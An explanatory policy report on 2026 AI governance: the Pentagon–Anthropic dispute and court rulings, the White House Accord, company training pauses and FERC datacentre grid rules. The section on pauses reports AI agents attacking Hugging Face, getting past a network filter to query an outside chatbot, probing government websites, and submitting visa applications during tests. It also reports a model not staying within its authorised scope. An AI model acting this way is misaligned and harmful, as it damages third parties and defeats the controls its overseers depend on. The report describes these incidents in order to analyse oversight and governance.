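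In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar clause in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

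Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over his department. A serious argument for this position is that voters can hold a President, but not a supplier, responsible for military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. Such a call during an attack could lead to deaths. Amodei answered that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch.

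Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the President direct private industry for national defence. The original definition of national defence covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress later added energy production, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure protection, among other things (Mehra, 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*). Supplying an AI model to the armed forces fits this definition much more easily than some past uses of the Act, such as speeding up baby formula production in 2022.

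Title I of the Act lets the President give government orders priority over a company's other orders, require a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Title III lets the government expand production with loans and subsidies, which a company can turn down, and Title VII lets it gather information.

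Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the strength of the government's case would depend on what it demanded. Most of the answers below follow his analysis. The answer in the information-gathering row follows from the power itself, since a duty to report does not require a company to supply anything.

| Power | Claude on its existing terms | Claude without the two restrictions | A retrained Claude |
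|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Yes, a well-established use | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Compelled contracts and allocation | Probably, but largely untested | Disputed, leaning towards the government | Doubtful |
| Information gathering | No, only reports and records | No | No |

The most likely demand, shown in the middle column, was for Claude without the restrictions. The government could argue that this is the same product sold on different terms. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The regulations let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that. The allocation power is broader because it expressly lets the President set conditions. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who analysed Trump's order on state laws,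 thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

The court record supports the government on this point. Anthropic's restrictions had no technical effect on the installed model, so removing them would have changed only the contract.

If Claude's training made it refuse a task, the Pentagon might want Anthropic to train a version that complied, which looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has argued that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make. The regulations also let companies refuse orders for items they do not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

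The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, finding that it sought a power Congress had chosen not to grant. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that gives much weaker support for compulsion than the Defense Production Act. Forced retraining would also raise the unsettled First Amendment question of whether a developer's training choices are a form of expression.

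Defying an order under the Act can be a crime, so Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which can happen within days. Rozenshtein suggested that the legal uncertainty might itself help the government, since a credible threat can change a company's behaviour without a court ruling. Hegseth never issued an order, and the threat did not change Anthropic's behaviour.

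Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. When Hegseth made his threat, the latest extension ran only through September 2026, so a President would need another renewal to use Title I after that. Congress let the Act lapse once before, in September 1990, and President George H. W. Bush relied on an executive order that imitated some of its provisions during the Gulf War.

### Biden's reporting rule

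Before 2026, the government used the Defense Production Act on AI developers mainly to require reports. Biden's October 2023 order told developers to report on the training, security and testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden relied on Title VII of the Act, which lets the President demand information needed to administer the Act or to study an industry.

Mehra, writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that this exceeded the statute. In her view, Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies of tangible goods in a crisis, while Biden was collecting information about speculative future dangers and social harms such as discrimination and job losses. Her objection has some force against those social aims but is weaker against reports on hacking ability or the theft of model weights, because the Act's definition of critical infrastructure includes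 "cyber-based" systems. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

Biden's rule would have made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the Act does not apply to AI at all. But having to file reports is a much smaller burden than having to supply a model on the government's terms.

### The supply chain designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day.

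Hegseth made the designation under two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from work on those systems, but he must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and he must tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate what the government buys.

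Neither statute let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for that part of his announcement. It still hurt Anthropic's business, as more than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with worries about being associated with it, and one partner moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a rival's model. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, far less than the other business the government threatened.

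### How two courts saw the same events

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. One went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because challenges under FASCSA start there. The other, covering the remaining claims, went to a district court in California, where Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

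The government answered Anthropic's retaliation claim by telling Lin that a contract dispute involved no protected speech, and that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. She rejected both arguments. The restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon cleared and praised the company. Officials did not raise a supply chain risk until the dispute was public, and they punished Anthropic the day after Amodei's statement. In his four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

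The government normally has extra latitude to restrict the speech of its employees and contractors. Lin held that this latitude did not apply, because officials had gone beyond managing a contract and tried to cut Anthropic off from private companies. She added that the government would have lost even if it had applied.

Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found little in its case that warranted deference. Hegseth had proposed to treat Anthropic as essential to defence days before he called it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government no longer defended the memo's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin read § 3252 as a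 law against covert sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond first.

The D.C. Circuit saw the case differently from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

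Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Since FASCSA refers to "any person", the majority did not require hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point, arguing that FASCSA requires the same malice as § 3252.

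The majority relied partly on an episode in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency. This is weak evidence because the agency, which Lin identifies as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. But in the California case, the government did not dispute that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and tests each one first.

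A better argument for the majority is that testing cannot fully predict what a model will do in combat. At the oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This argument justifies caution about AI in weapons, which was Anthropic's own position, but it is a poor reason to exclude Anthropic and buy from its competitors, whose models are just as opaque.

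In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This defence of the Pentagon does not depend on Claude's technology. Such uncertainty would justify choosing another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not explain why ordinary procurement rules were inadequate.

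The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, because "adversary" is narrower than "any person", but they are harder to reconcile on motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that the FASCSA order had no connection to Anthropic's public advocacy and resulted from its refusal of a contract term. Lin had concluded from the same events that the refusal alone would not have led to the punishment. The majority also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the Act's advance procedures as harmless.

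Lin's permanent injunction blocks the § 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider boycott, but the FASCSA order, which the D.C. Circuit upheld, matters more to contractors because it still lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could now use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose terms conflict with its operational needs.

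Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant the petition because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, and full appeals courts rehear very few cases.

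### Contract, compulsion or purchase

A designation can exclude a company, but it cannot make the company supply anything. A government that wants a privately owned model has three main ways to get it:

| | Contract | Compulsion under Title I | Purchase of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Procurement law and the company's consent | The Defense Production Act, while in force | Owners' consent or a statute, plus money from Congress |
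| Time | Several months of talks in this case, without agreement | Days to issue an order, and possibly days for a court to suspend it | Probably many months |
| Cost | Up to $200 million over two years | The price of the service, plus litigation | Market value, probably hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Result | The existing model on agreed terms | The existing model, perhaps on new terms | The weights and the right to retrain them |

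Nationalisation would give the government the most control, but the President could not do it alone. Under the steel seizure case, he would need a statute, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. The original Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A surviving section of the 1948 conscription law lets the President take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain military orders, but it refers to "articles or materials", and a court might not accept that the phrase covers a hosted AI service.

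The United States has taken over a large industry before. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways under a power Congress had granted the previous year. Congress set the terms of compensation in March 1918, and the owners got their railways back in 1920. A railway keeps most of its value when its managers change, but an AI laboratory depends on researchers who could resign and join a competitor. The government could therefore pay for the whole company and be left with a model that soon falls behind because nobody is improving it.

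### What a rival supplier changes

The Pentagon did not need Anthropic's model if it could get a similar one elsewhere. By late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal as Anthropic's collapsed. In a leaked memo to Anthropic staff, CEO Dario Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

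Anthropic could still refuse to sell an unrestricted Claude, but this did not stop the military from using AI for purposes the company objected to. Each competitor that accepted "all lawful uses" made Anthropic's refusal less of a problem for the Pentagon. The company kept some bargaining power because replacing Claude took time, which is why Hegseth wanted its services to continue for up to six months after he called it a risk. A better model could restore more of that power. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. The National Security Agency and NASA were also starting to use the model, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

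A supplier's terms therefore protect against mass surveillance or unreliable weapons only while the government needs that supplier. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI instead. Raul (2026), who signed a brief supporting Anthropic, agrees in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. It would also fit within Hegseth's own contract clause, because a use Congress had banned would no longer be lawful.

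## The White House Accord and company decisions to slow down

Congress has passed no law on how AI developers must control their own models, so national policy in 2026 depended on what the companies agreed to do. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises about internal controls and outside audits. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

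### One page of promises

The Accord has one page of text and one page of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. It describes four "layers of controls and audits" for a company that trains and deploys frontier models:

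- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep the model from hacking.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

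The wording commits the companies to less than this list suggests. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies pointed out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A company that believes it should hire an auditor but never does would not have broken its word. The only thing the companies say they "will" do is "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

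The official's reading is a little too harsh. The Accord ends with a firmer line, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. But that line includes no date or minimum standard. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

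President Biden had obtained similar promises in July 2023 from seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September. The 2023 commitments were also voluntary but more specific. The companies promised to have outside experts test models before release, protect model weights from theft, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

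The 2026 Accord adds a board committee and an audit of the company's controls, but far fewer companies signed it than joined the 2023 commitments. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and two Palantir executives attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. All three companies had joined the 2023 commitments. Musk's xAI, which had not joined them, signed the Accord.

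### A test from foreign-investment reviews

The former official had worked for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks and can approve a deal on conditions. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The committee can also punish violations, and in 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaking an agreement that set such conditions.

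The official judged the Accord as a whole by this test. Applied to each provision, the first three criteria give these results:

| Provision | Effective? | Verifiable? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Possibly, but with no minimum standard | Only with access to company systems | By the internal team and the auditor |
| Internal team | Only if managers let it delay a launch | Its existence is easy to confirm, its influence is not | By the board committee |
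| External auditor | Depends on the access the company grants | The hiring is easy to confirm, the findings only if published | By the board committee |
| Board committee | Only if its members know enough to challenge managers | Its membership is easy to confirm, its decisions are not | By nobody outside the company |
| Regular meetings | Only through the standards they produce | Yes, if the companies publish the results | Yes, on the same condition |

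None of the five is enforceable, because the Accord contains no penalty and gives no outside body the power to impose one. It also lets each company choose its own auditor and tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

The third and fourth layers resemble financial auditing at American public companies, where an outside auditor reports to a committee of directors. Financial audits work partly because a statute requires them, a public board inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The Accord copies the arrangement without those sanctions.

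### Pauses and a withheld release

The most burdensome restraints of 2026 were those that companies imposed on themselves. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The pause affected work to prepare its latest models for deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

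A second pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

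OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

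In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and for the industry to coordinate its pace. He committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Three days later, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

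| Decision | Who decided | Who could check it | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in August | OpenAI | Its own staff | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's wider pause in September | OpenAI | Its own staff | OpenAI |
| Shelving the GPT-6.1 Astra release | OpenAI | Anyone could see that it was not on sale, but only staff could see any internal use | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pause in training environments and cyber evaluations | Anthropic | Its own staff and any outside partners in the evaluations | Anthropic |
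| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | The evaluators, and the public if they may publish | Either company, unless a contract prevents it |

Embedded evaluators could change the third column for the other four decisions. A competitor has little reason to match a training pause it cannot confirm. If evaluators could see a company's training runs and report that they had stopped, competitors would have more reason to believe the pause was real. The evaluators would need lasting access and the freedom to publish their findings, but a company that granted these voluntarily could later withdraw them.

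### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had already shown how easily a company can change a voluntary rule. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

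A reasonable argument for the change is that if one cautious company stops while its rivals continue, less cautious companies may soon have the most advanced models. But under the new condition, Anthropic does not have to pause when the race is close, which is when it has the most reason to cut corners. The company still paused some training that summer, but a few weeks without certain training environments set it back much less than halting development would have.

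Even an unconditional pledge would leave the company to judge its own safeguards. According to an expert response from the Council on Foreign Relations to Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, the major developers had promised to pause deployment if their safeguards were insufficient, but had not agreed on what would be sufficient or who should decide.

California law now makes some of these promises enforceable. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

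### The case for relying on consent

Companies can act much faster than Congress, and they can delay their own products without a congressional vote. OpenAI stopped a training run and announced a broader pause within days of the September incident, while the FRONTIER Act had been before Congress since July. Company engineers also know more than legislators about what a training run is doing and which part of it to stop.

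Voluntary practice can also lead to law. SB 53 largely wrote into law what the major developers already did, and the Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Zuckerberg called the Accord a "significant positive step" because the leader of every major American lab had committed to several layers of review.

Critics object that the companies still profit from moving quickly. The former foreign-investment official argued that the Accord does not change the companies' commercial incentive to keep testing frontier capabilities. A signatory that delays a model may lose customers to a company that never signed, or to a Chinese developer.

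The companies' willingness to cooperate may also depend on politics. After the November election, Novak argued in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that technology executives had courted Trump to get favourable regulation and would do so less as his power declined. Novak is a hostile commentator guessing at their motives, but if the guess is right, the companies' promises are a weak basis for a policy meant to outlast Trump's presidency.

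The 2026 pauses show that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch. But most of the pauses came after the companies had disclosed security breaches, when caution also helped protect their reputations. It is much less certain that a company would stop for a danger that only its own staff had noticed.

Antitrust law may limit how much companies can cooperate to slow down. A developer is free to delay its own model, but an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could be an illegal restraint of trade. The Accord mostly avoids this risk because it deals with controls and audits. Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace of development would be riskier, and companies might want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability before they tried it.

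### What the government added

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC, and Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. Trump said the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force's report is due around February 2027.

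At its first meeting, the Force commissioned studies from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he explained why the Force was considering mandatory reporting by citing an incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Officials told the company to help the affected organisations patch their systems.

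The Force cannot impose mandatory reporting by itself. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, Hindustan Times reported. But the government's requests can influence the signatories even without a penalty attached, particularly a company whose models the Commerce Department took offline in June. The signatories are also left unsure which requests they can safely refuse.

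Unlike the Force, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and can sue those that deceive their customers. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company never held a belief stated in the Accord, but it could much more easily prove that a company falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, the President can dismiss the commissioners who would decide whether to bring such a case.

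The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force two days after the November election. According to Novak, its job is to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters, so it does little to police the laboratories.

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, unveiled a bill that would be far more binding than the Accord. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The law would apply even to companies that had not signed the Accord. But only Congress can create a Cabinet department, and the bill would have to get past a Senate filibuster and a President who says regulation should not stifle AI.

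A ban would also need to define carefully what it covers. Six days after Sanders unveiled his bill, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. He gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of the new term.

Congress can investigate without passing a law. Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. From January, their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which Trump cannot veto.

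### The first deadlines

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the Force met representatives of the six signatories. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a "nonbinding accord". The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They will also announce by then their plans for introducing technical controls in critical areas, including cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026).

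The signatories are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is weaker, and CNA reported that the companies "will aim" to convene them by the same date. The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Microsoft helped found the forum but has not signed the Accord.

These dates make the promises easier to check, because from 1 January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. However, Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies have no deadline for completing an audit and face no clear penalty for missing the dates they do have. They are also due to hire their auditors a month before they must settle the minimum standards, so the auditors may start work without knowing what to measure the controls against.

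## Who decides when a datacentre gets electricity

Training larger models requires larger datacentres, which cannot open without electricity. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for a national rule to speed up grid connections. On 18 June 2026 FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators, which run the high-voltage grid and power markets across much of the country, to defend or rewrite their own rules. All six had proposed changes by early December, but FERC had not yet ruled on them.

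### The line in the Federal Power Act

In the Federal Power Act, Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over interstate transmission and over wholesale sales, in which a utility or trader buys electricity to resell it. States kept authority over local distribution lines, most decisions about power plants, and retail sales to the homes and businesses that use the electricity. The rates and terms that FERC oversees must be "just and reasonable" and must not unduly favour one customer over another.

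Supplying a large datacentre with electricity involves both state and federal regulation. The datacentre buys electricity at retail, so the state regulates what its utility charges. But a datacentre that draws 500 megawatts uses about as much power as 400,000 average American homes, and serving it may require new high-voltage lines and substations. The cost of that equipment goes into transmission rates that FERC regulates and that other customers also pay. FERC uses this effect on transmission rates to justify its involvement, according to the law firm White & Case.

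The Supreme Court sided with federal authority in two leading cases about this line. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), it let FERC regulate wholesale-market payments to customers who cut their electricity use, because those payments directly affect wholesale prices. Three months later, in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), it struck down Maryland's scheme to get a new power plant built, because the state had in effect reset a wholesale price.

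### One request, six orders

Wright made his request under section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the Energy Secretary propose a rule to FERC but leaves the decision to the commissioners. He wanted standard procedures for connecting customers that use more than 20 megawatts, according to Power Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). FERC reviewed more than 3,500 pages of comments and promised in April to take "quick, efficient, and legally durable" action by the end of June.

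FERC addressed one of the six June orders to PJM Interconnection, the country's largest grid operator. In FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the commissioners wrote that PJM's existing terms appeared to be unjust and unreasonable because they did not properly address:

- how a utility applies for transmission service on behalf of a large customer, how PJM and the owners of the lines study the request, and what the customer must do once connected
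- what grid upgrades cost, and how a standard contract could keep that cost from shifting to other customers
- what service to offer datacentres that are willing to limit their use of the grid at certain times
- how to treat power plants that serve a datacentre nearby or on the same site

FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. Wright's 20-megawatt threshold would have covered many more customers. FERC also told PJM to report within 30 days on how it would find enough generation for large loads.

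The commissioners asserted "exclusive authority" over how grid operators study transmission service for large loads, but declined to settle how far their jurisdiction extends over other parts of the process, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). Chairman Laura Swett said the orders did not intrude on the states' authority to choose power plants, decide where connections go or regulate retail sales.

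Under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, FERC can impose its own terms on an operator only after finding the existing terms unlawful. Under section 205, the operator proposes new terms, which FERC can accept or reject. FERC encouraged the six operators to use section 205 and allowed them up to 90 extra days to consult their members. But Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the answers if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

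### PJM's shortage

PJM serves 13 states and the District of Columbia, including the cluster of datacentres in northern Virginia. In 2025 it forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and that datacentres would account for 30 of them.

PJM holds auctions that pay generators in advance to be available when demand peaks. The auction for the year beginning in June 2027 fell about 6,600 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement, according to Certrec, a compliance firm. FERC Commissioner David Rosner called that result "unacceptable". At the time, a PJM executive told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that the next demand forecast could be significantly lower, partly because PJM was checking proposed datacentres more strictly. The following auction, held in July 2026, still fell 6,831 megawatts short.

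PJM has no recognised power to turn large customers away. Its independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to declare that PJM could refuse any it could not serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint on 23 March 2026, finding that the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any legal requirement without this power, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026).

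PJM needs help from states and companies to speed up new power plants. In June FERC (2026) approved a temporary fast track for up to ten large generation projects a year. Each project needs a commitment from the relevant state authorities to support faster siting. In a concurring statement, a FERC commissioner acknowledged that PJM also depends on the states, electricity suppliers and developers to finance, permit and build the plants.

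PJM also proposed a one-time purchase of up to 6,831 megawatts of new capacity, with contracts of up to 15 years. It would pay an average of at most $555 per megawatt per day, or about $1.4 billion a year for the full amount at that price. FERC accepted the proposal on 29 September but suspended it until 28 February 2027, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). FERC found most of the design reasonable but was not convinced by how PJM would divide the cost.

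PJM had wanted to charge each utility area according to its expected growth in demand. FERC worried that this measure would miss new datacentres already in PJM's baseline forecast. An area with many of them could then appear to be growing slowly, and customers elsewhere would pay for power plants that the area needed.

### The plan to cut off new datacentres first

On 13 August, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve an Interim Resource Adequacy Service. The plan would cover large loads starting service after 1 June 2027. A datacentre that brought enough new generating capacity to cover its peak demand would get ordinary service. One that did not could still connect, but PJM could have the uncovered part of the datacentre's demand cut when supplies ran dangerously low. PJM would do this before calling on the customers it already pays to reduce their use in an emergency.

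A 500-megawatt datacentre that brought 300 megawatts of new capacity would therefore have had 200 megawatts exposed to these cuts. Starting with the auction for 2029/2030, PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for those 200 megawatts. This would have kept the datacentre's demand from raising capacity prices for households.

PJM tried to keep its role within federal jurisdiction. It would tell a local utility how many megawatts to cut, while state regulators and the utility would decide how to make the cuts and share the costs. PJM called this "cooperative federalism". It also argued that new large loads formed a separate class of customer because their demand would cause the shortage.

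On 9 October, FERC rejected the curtailment plan and the rules on bringing new capacity. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*, FERC found that the curtailment plan would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates" and appeared to discriminate against large loads. PJM had left the details to the states but had still decided which group of retail customers would lose power first.

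FERC had approved a similar arrangement for the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. It lets large customers connect early if they accept interruptions until enough generation or transmission is in place. PJM had cited this service as a model, but the service is optional and temporary, whereas PJM would have imposed its condition on every new large load that did not bring enough capacity.

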